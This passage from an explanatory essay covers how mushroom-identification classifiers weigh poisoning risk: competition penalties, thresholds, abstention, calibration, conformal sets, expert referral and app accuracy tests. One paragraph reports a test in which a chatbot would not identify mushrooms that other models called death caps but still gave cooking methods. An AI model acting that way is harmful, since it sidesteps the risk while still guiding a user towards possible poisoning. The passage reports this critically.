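The winner's sensitivity and specificity were almost the same as those of the invented classifier above. At the competition's low base rate, about 1 in 700 of the mushrooms the winner labelled non-poisonous was poisonous. At a base rate of 5%, about 1 in 350 would be.

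*Overview of FungiCLEF 2024* (Picek, Šulc and Matas, 2024) reports the results of the next competition, which kept the same two penalties. The team with the second-lowest species error, chirmy, misnamed 26.9% of observations and had a poison loss of 0.396. Another team, upupup, misnamed 37.7% but had a poison loss of only 0.072. Although chirmy's program was much more accurate at naming species, it was more than five times worse when ranked by the harm it might do to someone choosing what to eat.

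These pairs of figures could be misleading, because teams could enter a different program for each measure. A team's two scores might come from one program that was excellent at naming species and another that was excellent at avoiding poison. *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification* (Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer, 2024) gives both scores for a single program from each of the top five teams, and the contrast between chirmy and upupup remains. The table also includes a program that the team DS@GT submitted after the deadline, which the organisers tested in the same way.

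| Team | Species error | Poison loss | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IES (winner) | 0.311 | 0.090 | 0.401 |
| jack-etheredge | 0.244 | 0.163 | 0.407 |
| upupup | 0.390 | 0.072 | 0.462 |
| chirmy | 0.269 | 0.415 | 0.684 |
| TingTing1999 | 0.275 | 0.438 | 0.713 |
| DS@GT (after the deadline) | 0.216 | 0.129 | 0.345 |

Since each missed danger adds 100 points, a poison loss of 0.072 means at most 7 missed dangers in 10,000 observations, and a loss of 0.415 means at most 41. The programs are now more than two years old, so today's best would probably make fewer errors of both kinds, but accuracy would still be a poor guide to safety.

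The DS@GT program had the lowest species error and a fairly low poison loss, so a team doesn't have to give up one to get the other. *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning* (Chiu, Heil and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built it. Technical problems forced the team to enter an under-tuned substitute in the competition itself. The substitute named 61% of observations correctly, but its poison loss of 1.604 was worse than that of a program that answered "poisonous" every time.

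### Putting the cost into training

A developer can build the relative harm of the two errors into the training, or train the classifier as usual and weigh the harms when it picks an answer. One way to build it into the training is to change the mix of examples. According to Elkan's formula, moving the threshold from 50% to about 1% means keeping only one in every 100 safe examples, or giving each of them a hundredth of the weight. But Elkan argued that this has little effect on Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, two common kinds of classifier at the time. He recommended training on the data as they are and then using the probabilities to choose the answer with the least expected harm. The FungiCLEF teams used neural networks, and several tried both approaches.

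The 2023 winners added a second penalty to the usual one for naming the wrong species (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2023, *Entropy-guided Open-set Fine-grained Fungi Recognition*). For each poisonous mushroom in the training data, the program averages the five highest raw scores among the poisonous species and the five highest among the edible ones. The added penalty grows as the edible average rises relative to the poisonous one. In a test on one of their models, it reduced the poison loss from 0.287 to 0.207 and left the species error almost unchanged, at about 0.21.

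Ren and colleagues needed the extra penalty because a better method of spotting unknown species had cut the species error from 0.338 to 0.210 but raised the poison loss from 0.190 to 0.254. They attribute the rise to the program labelling more mushrooms as unknown, including some poisonous ones.

This is partly a fault in the scoring. As Wolf and colleagues note, the poison measure counts "unknown" as edible. A program that labelled a death cap "unknown" was therefore penalized 100 points, although that label gives a forager no reason to eat it. A program that gave an edible name to a poisonous species absent from its training data received no penalty on this measure. Anyone who uses these penalties for a foraging app should change this rule.

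Chiu and colleagues also added a penalty for getting edibility wrong, with a tenth of the weight of the penalty for getting the species wrong. When they had a smaller model predict toxicity as well as species, its accuracy barely changed (68.9%, against 69.1% without), but they don't report the effect on the poison loss. Accuracy and safety again moved in different directions when they combined two models. Accuracy on their own test data rose to 78.0%, above that of either model alone, but the poison loss was 0.385, compared with 0.322 for the more accurate model.

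The direction of such a penalty is easy to get wrong. *OpenWGAN-GP for Fine-Grained Open-Set Fungi Classification* (Etheredge, 2024) describes the program that came second in the 2024 competition. Its formula for the poison penalty puts the weight of 100 on edible mushrooms, which penalises calling an edible mushroom poisonous rather than calling a poisonous one edible. The accompanying text also reverses the competition's penalties for the two errors, although an earlier passage states them correctly. If the code followed the formula, training pushed the program towards the more dangerous error. The program still had the lowest species error in the competition, so someone looking only at accuracy would not have noticed.

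In *Say No to the Poisonous Fungi* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024), the upupup team trained its program directly on expected cost. The team first merged the 49 poisonous species into one class, so that the main model only had to recognise a mushroom as poisonous. A second model then identified the species. To calculate the training penalty for each picture, the team multiplied the probability the program gave each label by the cost of that label, then added up the results.

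Tan and colleagues could not use the competition's penalties unchanged. Those set no penalty for mistaking one edible species for another, so training on them would not have taught the program to tell edible species apart. The new penalties were 5 for the wrong species within the right group (edible or poisonous), 10 for calling an edible mushroom poisonous and 100 for calling a poisonous one edible. Training on these reduced the poison loss from 0.483 to 0.287, while the species error rose from 0.365 to 0.381.

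### Putting the cost into the decision

Tan and colleagues then added a threshold to the trained program. If the probability of the poisonous class was above 1%, the program had to name a poisonous species, however likely an edible one seemed. This cut the poison loss from 0.287 to 0.123, and the species error rose only from 0.381 to 0.395. They tried several thresholds, and the loss fell each time they lowered it:

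| Threshold | Poison loss |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.258 |
| 15% | 0.237 |
| 10% | 0.204 |
| 5% | 0.184 |
| 1% | 0.123 |

The best of these thresholds is almost exactly the 1 in 101 that the formula gives for a cost ratio of 100. The match is limited evidence for the formula, because the paper reports no results for thresholds below 1%.

The winning team, IES, used a method that Wolf and colleagues call poisonous re-ranking. If the highest-scoring poisonous species has more than a set fraction of the top score, the program ranks it first. With the fraction at one tenth, a poisonous species with a score of 7% would rank above an edible one with 60%. Re-ranking reduced the poison loss on the validation data from 0.181 to 0.076, but raised the species error from 0.410 to 0.416, or about 6 more misidentified observations in every 1,000.

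At one twentieth, the poison loss rose slightly, to 0.079, because the extra false alarms added more to it than the missed dangers they prevented would have. If only two species were possible and their scores were accurate probabilities, counting a missed danger 100 times as heavily as a false alarm would call for an even lower fraction, one hundredth. The program's scores for poisonous species must therefore often have been higher than the real risk, probably because the team trained it with label smoothing, which deliberately gives wrong labels a share of the target score.

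A developer therefore can't apply the formula's threshold directly to a network's raw scores. The developer has to either correct the scores first or try several cut-offs on labelled data and choose the best, as Wolf and colleagues did. Elkan recommends trying cut-offs for a simple kind of classifier that ranks cases well but gives probabilities that are too extreme.

Re-ranking also has a weakness that doesn't show in the competition score. It compares the top species with one poisonous species at a time, whereas the expected-cost rule adds up the probabilities of all the dangerous ones. In the earlier example, the top edible species had a probability of 80% and the deadly species had 8% in total. If that 8% were split between two deadly species, at 5% and 3%, neither would reach a tenth of 80%, and the program would still name the edible species. The merged class that Tan and colleagues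 used avoids this problem.

A developer can change the decision step without new training, and can adjust it whenever the weights given to the two errors change. But this mostly reduces one error by increasing the other, whereas better recognition can reduce both. When Wolf and colleagues gave their program the place, date and habitat as well as the photographs, the poison loss fell from 0.068 to 0.051 and the species error from 0.378 to 0.329. Teaching it to recognise a mushroom's genus (its group of closely related species) cut the poison loss from 0.220 to 0.181 and slightly improved its naming of species. Wolf and colleagues think this worked because most genera in the data contain only edible species, so a program that gets the genus right seldom confuses those species with poisonous ones.

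### The cost disappears from the competition

The poison penalty lasted two years. The 2024 overview proposed concentrating future work on species with few training pictures, and the next competition did so. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* (Janouskova, Matas and Picek, 2025) reports that 74 teams took part, up from seven the year before. The organisers ranked teams by how often the right species was among their program's five best guesses. The data supplied with the pictures included toxicity, but it had no effect on the ranking.

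That measure suits an expert who wants a shortlist. It could be worse than ordinary accuracy for a forager, because a program that ranked an edible species first and the death cap fifth would count as correct on a photograph of a death cap.

LifeCLEF (2026) lists five challenges, on individual animals, wildlife sounds, marine images, plant pests and plants, but none on fungi. A team that wants to show its mushroom classifier is safer than a rival's therefore no longer has a current FungiCLEF ranking to cite. However, FungiTastic's *Evaluation Protocols*, the instructions for the larger collection of fungus data behind the 2025 competition, still include a cost-weighted measure. *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2023* (2023) also describes a sister competition that penalised some errors, such as mistaking a venomous snake for a harmless one, more than others.

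### Can anyone put a price on a death?

Many people will object to weighing the two errors against each other at all. They might say that no number of thrown-away mushrooms is as bad as a child's death, so any ratio assigned to the two errors is a mistake, however high.

The usual reply is that every threshold implies a ratio, whether or not anyone chose it. Rearranging the formula gives a ratio of (1 − *t*) / *t* for a threshold of *t*. If an app shows "edible" when the chance of danger is up to 5%, its threshold implies that a poisoning is 19 times as bad as a lost meal. At 1%, the figure is 99. Developers who refuse on principle to choose a number, and leave the standard training as it is, treat the two errors as equally bad, which the objectors surely don't want.

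They could answer, consistently, that the threshold should be zero. Softmax never gives a species a probability of exactly zero, so the app would never call any mushroom edible, though it could still suggest names to people who record species. The French advice not to rely on a recognition app when deciding what to eat has much the same effect. But if the principle applies to every source of advice, it rules out eating wild mushrooms altogether, because pharmacists and mycologists can make mistakes too.

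The ratio compares a lost meal with a missed danger, rather than with a death, and most people who eat something poisonous survive. Amatoxin poisoning usually kills 10% to 20% of the people it affects, so a threshold of 0.01% limits the risk of death from each mushroom to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50,000. People often accept small risks of death for ordinary pleasures, such as the risk of driving to the woods to forage.

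But they usually accept those risks for themselves, whereas a developer sets the threshold for strangers, and the person who picks the mushrooms may serve them to children who had no say. This is the strongest form of the objection, and the reply about implied ratios doesn't address it. Every app implies some ratio, but that doesn't show that the developer has the right to choose it or has chosen well. If developers published the ratio, as Rudner's argument would require, users could at least see how much risk the word "edible" allows.

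The FungiCLEF overviews give no reason for choosing a ratio of 100. It was a great improvement on 1, and it was high enough to show which classifiers too often mistook poisonous mushrooms for edible ones. But it would allow someone to eat a mushroom with a 0.9% chance of being poisonous. Some people might accept that risk if the poisonous species caused vomiting, but hardly anyone would if it were a death cap. For deadly species, a ratio of 10,000 seems closer to how people behave. At that ratio, a classifier as good as the 2023 winner should call a mushroom edible only when the probability that it is poisonous is far below the average for the mushrooms it now calls edible.

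## When the photograph cannot settle the question

The calculations so far assume that a classifier can estimate how likely a mushroom is to be dangerous. Sometimes it can't, because the photograph doesn't show the feature that separates two species or because the training data didn't include the species. The app can then decline to answer, list several species, name only a genus, ask for more information or refer the user to a person. All of these help when the classifier's confidence is low, but most of them rely on that confidence, so they help much less when the classifier gives an edible name with high confidence to a species that wasn't in its training data.

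### What a picture leaves out

The paddy straw mushroom and the death cap both begin as a pale egg wrapped in a skin, and both keep the torn skin as a sac around the base of the stem. Soil often hides the sac, and a forager who cuts the stem leaves it in the ground. The clearest difference is in the spores, which are white in the death cap and pink in the paddy straw mushroom. A photograph taken in the woods doesn't show their colour, which a forager can see only by leaving the cap on paper for several hours and looking at the powder that falls from the gills.

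Young mushrooms are especially hard to identify from a photograph. From the outside, a death cap still in its egg can pass for a small edible puffball. When cut in half, the death cap shows the outline of a cap and gills, whereas a young puffball is white and even all through. In their overview of the 2024 FungiCLEF competition, Picek and colleagues note that a species can look very different when young and when mature, and that humidity, light and soil also change its appearance.

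A photograph also doesn't capture smell or texture. Janouskova and colleagues show five small brown species that look much alike, including *Psathyrella fragrans*, which mycologists know for its scent. They add that in many cases only DNA or a microscope image of the spores can identify the species. *Transfer Learning and Mixup for Fine-Grained Few-Shot Fungi Classification* (2025), an entry to their competition, likewise notes that accurate identification often requires a microscope.

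A better set of photographs would supply some of the missing evidence. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of about 350,000 fungus sightings, nearly all Danish, with 630,000 photographs. That is an average of fewer than two per sighting, too few to show the cap, gills, stem base and cut flesh separately. Cooke, Günther and colleagues (2026) write in *Which fungi images matter for identification?* that it is poorly understood which views a classifier needs most. They are photographing four groups of fungi from up to nine set angles to find out.

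If two species look identical in a photograph, even the best possible classifier can only estimate the chance of each from how common it is. If the edible species is 49 times as common as the deadly one, the classifier should give a 2% chance of the deadly one, and more training pictures would not lower that figure. If calling a deadly mushroom edible is 100 times as bad as rejecting an edible one, 2% is too high for the app to label the mushroom "edible".

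### Species missing from the training data

The *unknown class* is everything absent from a classifier's training data that people may show it. An ordinary classifier has no label for this class, so it gives any species in it the name of a species it was trained on, as with the wolf in the first section.

Picek and colleagues report that roughly 30% of the observations in the validation and public test sets of the 2023 FungiCLEF competition were of species absent from the training data. The public test set covered 2,650 species, and the programs had trained on only 1,085 of them.

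The 30% is partly due to the organisers' decision to include only species with more than 30 images in the training set. FungiTastic has training data for 2,829 species, and its counts imply that only about 1,700 of some 50,000 test observations (3.4%) were of species with no training examples. A separate set holds species with one to four training observations. An app that covers more species will be shown fewer unfamiliar ones, at least in a country as well recorded as Denmark.

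Rare species also cause trouble when the training data include them. *Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification* (Traore, Hervet and Couturier, 2025) repeats the organisers' estimate that rarely recorded species account for about 20% of verified observations, or nearly 20,000. The FungiTastic counts don't support this. The dataset's rare-species set has 6,391 observations, under 2% of the total, although it covers about 40% of the species. A classifier therefore has to learn a large share of the species from a small share of the observations.

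The organisers designed the 2022 competition around unfamiliar species, which accounted for about 30% of the test observations. Programs could answer "unknown". *Overview of FungiCLEF 2022* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2022) reports that only four teams recognised more than 10% of these observations as unfamiliar. The winner recognised 7%. The team that recognised the most, 45%, was among the worst at naming species. The scoring gave teams little reason to improve at this, because it averaged results over the 1,165 familiar species.

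### How good are the classifiers now?

FungiTastic's labels and data splits make it a more realistic test than most. Experts checked the labels, but an expert can misread a photograph, and a classifier that repeats the mistake counts as correct. FungiTastic therefore includes a test set of 2,041 observations of 725 species, with names confirmed by DNA.

The team also split the data by year, using sightings up to the end of 2021 for training, 2022 for tuning and 2023 for testing. The more common random split puts photographs from the same season in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier than real use. The mix of species changes from year to year, so the test set differs from the training set, as a new season does for an app trained on past ones.

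The best network in the paper correctly identified 75.3% of test observations. It scored 44.5 out of 100 on a measure that gives rare species the same weight as common ones. The paper doesn't give a separate result for the DNA-confirmed set, so it is unclear how much expert error affects the 75.3%. The network's design dates from 2021, and newer ones probably do better.

Accuracy is much lower for species with very few training examples. Janouskova and colleagues report that a simple method identified 13% of observations correctly when it had one training observation of the species and 40% when it had four. The winning team's program in 2025 did far better, but its five best guesses still left out the right species 21% of the time.

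### Noticing an unfamiliar species

A classifier can be confident about a species it wasn't trained on because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. Suppose a photograph of a familiar mushroom gets raw scores of 12, 6 and 5 for three species, and one of an unfamiliar mushroom gets 4, −2 and −3. The differences are the same, so softmax gives the first species a probability of 99.7% in both cases, even though the unfamiliar mushroom doesn't match any of the three well.

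One remedy is to look at the highest raw score before softmax and treat a low one as a sign of an unfamiliar species. The FungiTastic tests compared random pairs of observations, one of a familiar species and one of an unfamiliar species. This method scored the familiar one higher in 84% of pairs, and the highest softmax probability from the same network did so in 80%. With features from a different network, the softmax probability did better, so neither method is reliably better.

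An 84% success rate on pairs is far too low for a safety check. On the usual reading of another measure in the paper, a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar observations rejected at best 37% of unfamiliar ones. With that cut-off, the classifier would wrongly reject about 2,400 familiar observations in the whole test set and give familiar names to nearly 1,100 unfamiliar ones. The check is also weakest where a forager most needs it, because an unfamiliar species that closely resembles an edible one is the most likely to get a high raw score.

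### The price of "unknown"

How readily a program should answer "unknown" depends on how serious each mistake is. For programs serving users who record species, Picek and colleagues in 2023 set a penalty of 10 points for giving an unfamiliar species a familiar name, 1 point for confusing two familiar species and 0.1 for calling a familiar species "unknown".

These penalties lead to a strict rule. Let *u* be the probability that the species is unfamiliar and *q* the probability of the most likely familiar species. Naming that species has an expected cost of 10*u* + (1 − *u* − *q*), and answering "unknown" has an expected cost of 0.1 × (1 − *u*). Naming it is cheaper only if

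*q* > 0.9 + 9.1*u*

Even when there is no chance that the species is unfamiliar, the program should name it only if it is more than 90% sure. If *u*, the chance of an unfamiliar species, is above about 1%, the program should never give a name. The exact limit is 1 in 101, the same as for poison, because 10 is 100 times 0.1.

The competing programs were much less cautious than this. The winner's average penalty was 1.9 points per observation, and the other three programs in the final evaluation averaged between 2.9 and 3.7. A program that always answered "unknown" would have averaged less than 0.1. According to the overview, no team that described its methods had tuned its decisions for each set of penalties. If unfamiliar species made up 30% of the final test too, the winner's overall error rate implies that it probably gave the names of familiar species to about six in ten observations of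 unfamiliar ones.

The penalties also have a flaw, since a program that never names anything would have beaten every entry. A useful test of caution has to measure how often the program answers as well as how serious its mistakes are. The organisers dropped this set of penalties in 2024.

### Declining to answer

*Abstention* means declining to give a label because the risk of error is too high. The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *d* for abstaining, the program should answer only when its top probability is above 1 − *d*. When the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, that threshold is 90%. The 2023 penalties give the same threshold when every species is familiar.

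A foraging app can answer "edible" or "dangerous", or it can abstain. Suppose the penalty is 1 for wasting a safe mushroom, 100 for missing a dangerous one and 0.3 for abstaining, because the user then has to find out some other way. "Edible" is the best answer only if the probability of danger is below 0.3%, and "dangerous" is best only if it is above 70%. In between, the app should abstain. Without that option, the limit for "edible" would be about 1%, so an app that can abstain should be stricter about calling a mushroom safe.

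A more cautious app answers less often. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers. The table shows results for an invented classifier on 1,000 photographs of familiar species. The last column adds 50 photographs of unfamiliar species. The classifier is at least 95% confident in a wrong name for 4 of these 50, and at least 99% confident for 1 of those 4.

| Lowest confidence at which the app answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Share of answers that are wrong | The same share with 50 unfamiliar photographs added |
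| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 100% | 250 | 25% | 29% |
| 50% | 80% | 102 | 13% | 15% |
| 80% | 60% | 32 | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 40% | 8 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 99% | 20% | 1 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Raising the confidence limit to 99% removes nearly all the errors on familiar species, but the app then answers only one photograph in five. Photographs of unfamiliar species barely change the error rate in the top row but double it in the bottom row. If they made up 30% of submissions, about 1 in 10 answers given with at least 95% confidence would be wrong.

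For a forager, the limit should again apply to the total probability of danger, not to confidence in the species. If a classifier splits its probability evenly between two edible species, its confidence in each is only 50%, but its estimated probability of danger is zero.

The Danish app has a mild form of abstention. Picek and colleagues explain that if every suggested species has a probability below 50%, the app warns that the species may be unknown or that the picture may not contain a mushroom. It still lists its suggestions. This suits volunteers who compare the suggestions with other pictures, but a forager would need a much higher threshold.

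A chatbot can decline to identify what is in a photograph and still give advice that depends on the answer. In an example from *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026), a user sends a picture of "delicious mushrooms" and asks how to cook them. Two models identified the mushrooms as death caps, though the paper notes that the image doesn't establish the species. A third declined to identify them, then gave cooking methods in case the user was sure they were edible. That condition would not have stopped the user, who had already called the mushrooms delicious.

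A system that declines the hard cases can still get the others wrong. *Region-Guided Food-Package Evidence Extraction and Abstention-Aware Draft R3337 Screening* (2026) makes this point about its own system for reading food labels. Someone still has to check the answers the system gives.

### Does 95% mean 95%?

A 95% cut-off makes sense only if the classifier is right about 95% of the time when it reports 95%. *Calibration* is how closely the reported probabilities match how often the predictions are correct. Picek and colleagues warn that the kind of network they first used typically gives top probabilities that are too high, and that calibrating the probabilities can improve them.

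A common method is to divide all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax. The developer picks the temperature that gives the best fit between the probabilities and a set of labelled photographs kept out of training. Suppose a photograph gets raw scores of 6 for an edible species, 3 for the death cap and 2 for another edible species. Softmax gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. With a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 73.6%, 16.4% and 10%. The order stays the same, but the probability assigned to the death cap more than triples.

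Adjusting a classifier's confidence scores to match its overall accuracy may leave the scores for individual species badly wrong. If the classifier is slightly too cautious about thousands of common mushrooms and far too confident about a few rare ones, its average confidence can still equal its accuracy. The match can also fail in a new season or country, where the mix of species is different. No adjustment can provide a probability for a species that isn't on the classifier's list, so an app that is perfectly calibrated on familiar species may report 99% confidence when shown an unfamiliar one.

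### A list with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single name with a set of names, built so that a chosen percentage of such sets will contain the true one. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) describes the standard version. The developer takes labelled photographs that the classifier didn't train on and scores its error on each as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true species. With 999 photographs and a target of 95%, the developer takes the 950th smallest score. If that score is 0.97, the set for each new photograph includes every species with a probability of at least 3%.

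The method works with any classifier, even a poorly calibrated one, because a bad classifier just produces longer lists. But the new photographs must come from the same mix as the labelled ones. The *hit rate* is the share of lists that contain the true label. In papers on the subject, it is called "coverage", but here that word already means how often an app answers.

A 95% hit rate is a weak guarantee for a forager. If 10 of every 1,000 photographs show death caps, the sets could leave out the death cap all ten times and still meet the guarantee, which allows 50 misses. Treating a deadly mushroom called edible as 10,000 times worse than an edible one rejected seemed reasonable for deadly species. At that ratio, an app should call a mushroom edible only if the probability of danger is below 1 in 10,000, but a 95% guarantee allows 500 misses in 10,000.

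Most of the misses tend to be rare species. Ding and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 1,081 plant species with a target of 90%. The sets averaged only 1.57 species, but for 421 of the species they contained the right name no more than half the time. The classifier had been trained on few pictures of these plants and gave them probabilities near zero even when they were the right answer.

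One fix is to require a 90% hit rate for each species separately. No species then fell below 50%, but the average set grew to 780 of the 1,081 species, too many to be useful. The cause is a shortage of labelled photographs. The formula for this version implies that a classifier with a 90% guarantee can leave a species out of a set only if at least 9 labelled photographs of that species were kept out of training. A 95% guarantee requires 19, and a 99.9% guarantee requires 999. A developer might find 999 spare photographs of death caps, but not of a deadly species that people have recorded only a dozen times.

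As a compromise, Ding and colleagues divide each species' probability by how common the species is in the training data, which favours rare species. This cut the number of species with hit rates of 50% or less from 421 to 180, while the average set grew only to 2.57 species. They also gave extra weight to 33 threatened plants, which raised the hit rates for those plants and made the sets slightly longer. A mushroom app could give the same extra weight to deadly species, but the method guarantees only the overall hit rate, not the rate for each deadly species.

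A newer method guarantees an average hit rate across species, counting each species equally. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026) prove this guarantee in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* and extend it to averages across genera or any other groups. The method protects rare species better than the standard one does, but the average can stay high even if an app misses a deadly species every time. In an app with 1,000 species, that would lower the average by only a tenth of a percentage point.

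Their grouping could be adapted to serve foragers better. A developer could put all the deadly species in one group and guarantee a hit rate of 99.9% for that group alone. But common death caps would still dominate the group, so the guarantee would mean little for its rarest members. Species with no labelled photographs to spare are also a problem. If they carry too much of the total weight, the method has to list every species, but reducing their weight leaves them unprotected.

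The guarantee also assumes that the true species is on the list. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that the hit rate can fall short of its target by as much as the share of photographs showing unlisted species. If that share is 30%, sets designed to contain the right name 95% of the time can contain it at most 70% of the time.

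Xie and colleagues add a placeholder, the "joker", that stands for any species not yet seen. Their method first tests whether the photograph could show a new species, and includes the joker if the test can't rule this out. The test is related to the Good–Turing estimate, in which the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is roughly the share of past sightings that are of species recorded only once. If 30 of 1,000 sightings are of such species, the chance is about 3%.

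The joker, a label for any species absent from the earlier photographs, restores the promised hit rate as long as new photographs come from the same mix as the old ones. That condition fails when a forager photographs mushrooms on holiday in another country. The joker also doesn't show whether the new species is poisonous, so an app that advises on eating would have to treat every set with a joker as possibly deadly.

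### Naming only the genus

An app can also give a less specific answer that is more likely to be right. If a classifier assigns probabilities of 35%, 30% and 25% to three species of one genus, no single species is a safe answer, but the probabilities add up to 90% for the genus. iNaturalist suggests a genus or family when its model has low confidence in the species.

Accuracy rises as the answer gets broader. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested BioCLIP-2, a classifier for all kinds of living things, choosing from about a million labels. It named the right species 54.5% of the time and the right phylum, a much broader group, 92.5% of the time. But knowing the phylum doesn't help someone decide whether a mushroom is safe to eat, since the death cap and the common shop mushroom belong to the same one.

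The genus is more useful, because many genera contain no seriously poisonous species. If a genus has both edible and poisonous species, the app has to treat every species in it as if it were the most dangerous one. *Amanita* includes the death cap and also the blusher, which people eat after thorough cooking, so an app that can only narrow a mushroom down to *Amanita* should warn the user not to eat it. The genus can also help with species missing from the training data, because a classifier may still recognise that a mushroom is an *Amanita* and give the right warning.

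Naming only the genus fails when the classifier has the wrong genus. A classifier that mistakes a death cap, which is an *Amanita*, for a paddy straw mushroom would give the genus as *Volvariella*, which is also wrong. The same is true of the confirmed French case in which an app mistook a poisonous lepiota for a parasol mushroom, since the two belong to different genera.

### Asking for more photographs or the location

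When the classifier's prediction is uncertain, the app can prompt the user for missing evidence, such as a picture of the gills, the whole stem base or the mushroom cut in half. It can also prompt the user to enter where the mushroom was growing. On a FungiTastic subset of six genera, Picek and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points when they added the habitat, 1.2 with the material the fungus grew on, 0.9 with the month and 3.6 with all three.

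Picek and colleagues give a simple way to add this information to the Danish app without retraining the classifier. The program multiplies each species' probability by how common the species is in that habitat, divides by how common it is overall, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the classifier gives 60% to an edible species and 40% to a deadly one for a photograph taken in oak woods, where the edible species is half as common as usual and the deadly one four times as common. The scores become 0.3 and 1.6, which rescale to 16% and 84%.

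If nobody has recorded the deadly species in pine plantations, the same calculation gives it a multiplier of zero there, and the app would rule it out however closely it matched the photograph. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum multiplier for dangerous species. Adding more information doesn't always improve accuracy. Janouskova and colleagues report that the two best teams in 2025 used only the photographs, while another team tried adding the other data and gained nothing.

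Answering more questions also takes time, and some users will stop or guess. Extra photographs can't show a mushroom's smell or spore colour, although the app could prompt the user to make a spore print and photograph it the next day. With an unfamiliar species, five photographs may produce the same wrong name five times, and a program that averages the results will show more confidence than it should. An app that requests more information only when its confidence is low also won't request it for a wrong identification made with high confidence.

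### Passing the question to a person

*Referral* passes a case from the classifier to a human expert or a laboratory. The simplest version refers every case on which the classifier abstains. In *learning to defer*, the decision depends on how well the classifier and the expert are each likely to do on the case. A developer collects cases with the classifier's answer, the expert's answer and the correct answer, then trains a second program to predict which will do better on a new case. The system should refer a case if the expected harm from the expert's errors, plus the burden of asking, is less than the expected harm from the classifier's errors.

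Suppose a mushroom has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, and calling a dangerous mushroom edible carries a loss of 100. The expected loss from calling this one edible is 0.5. An expert who catches 19 of every 20 dangerous mushrooms would reduce that to 0.025. If visiting the expert adds a loss of 0.2 for the user, referral has a total expected loss of 0.225 and is the better choice, even though the app's own threshold of about 1% would have allowed the label "edible".

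How much an expert can help depends greatly on what they can examine. Picek and colleagues mention experiments with plants in which the best networks were about as accurate as human experts, but note that the experts saw only pictures, not the specimens they often examine in practice. Sending an expert the same photograph may therefore add little, whereas with the mushroom itself they can check the smell, the stem base, the cut flesh and, if necessary, the spores.

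The Atlas of Danish Fungi already refers identifications to volunteers. Picek and colleagues explain that each proposed name gets a score from 1 to 100, based on how rare the species is, whether the place and season fit, and how often the user has been right before. Other users can agree, which raises the score, or propose another name. The atlas accepts a name at a score of 80, but a small group of experts can overrule the result at any point. Unlike a confidence cut-off, the score makes a rare species harder to accept even if the classifier gives it high confidence. But the process suits records, which can wait, better than mushrooms that someone wants to cook that evening.

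Experts also have limited time. Picek and colleagues report that the many new contributors who joined after the Danish app's launch were a challenge for the experts who check records, and French poison centres have had the same problem in a more dangerous form. If an app with a million users referred one photograph per user each autumn, no country's mycologists could keep up. A developer who relies on referral needs to find out how many cases the experts can take, and tell users not to eat the mushroom while they wait.

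Learning to defer also depends on past cases, because the second program learns from examples of the classifier's mistakes. It has no such examples for a species missing from its training data. If the classifier identifies an unfamiliar poisonous mushroom as a familiar edible one with 99% confidence, the second program will probably treat the case as easy and not refer it to the expert.

The app could catch some of these cases by referring a mushroom to an expert whenever the suggested species has a deadly lookalike, whatever the confidence score. Even a "99% paddy straw mushroom" would go to a person. Users would get fewer instant answers, and experts would spend much of their time on mushrooms that the app had named correctly. The rule would still miss a poisonous species that nobody had yet listed as a lookalike.

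## Testing for errors that are rare and deadly

In 2026, researchers tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs of mushrooms, and even the best tool gave the wrong name about 15% of the time. That is a good reason not to rely on any of them to decide what to eat, but it doesn't measure how often a tool calls a deadly mushroom edible. Measuring that takes many separate specimens of each deadly species. An app that recognises 100 death caps out of 100 could still miss 3% of death caps in general. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 specimens with no misses, far more than tests of mushroom apps have used.

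### What the app tests found

The 2026 study appeared in *npj Science of Food*. An Australian news report, *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, describes a test on nearly 60 species in which the worst tool was wrong more than nine times out of ten. In one case, a tool identified a mushroom as an apple. Leduc adds that AI tools regularly confuse deadly species, including some amanitas, with common edible ones. This is the most important error, but neither report gives a rate for it.

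Even the 15% error rate is imprecise. If a tool names 85 of 100 photographs correctly, the usual 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar photographs runs from about 77% to 91%. The uncertainty is much greater for a single species, because the study averaged only about two photographs of each. A tool that recognised the death cap in both photographs could still miss it 78% of the time.

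An older Australian study, *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (Hodgson et al., 2023), gives separate results for poisonous species. It tested three apps on photographs of 78 specimens that an expert mycologist had identified. The table shows how often each app gave the right name.

| App | All specimens | Poisonous species | Death cap |
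| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

The apps rank differently in each column. Mushroom Identificator was the worst at naming poisonous species but the best at naming death caps. The death cap percentages are consistent with 15 specimens, of which the apps named 9, 10 and 4. If so, the top two differ by only one mushroom. The paper's 95% interval for Picture Mushroom's 49% runs from 0 to 100%. With 78 specimens, chance alone would give an interval of about 38% to 60%, so the app's accuracy must have varied a great deal within the test.

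Plant apps have a longer test record. *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*, a test of two apps in Alberta, reviews 14 studies published between 2019 and 2025. Scimex's *Using plant ID apps to forage could land you a deadly dinner* summarises a test in which Irish and British scientists used six apps to identify 38 plant species. The best two apps were wrong about one time in eight. Results varied widely between apps, especially on pictures of leaves without flowers.

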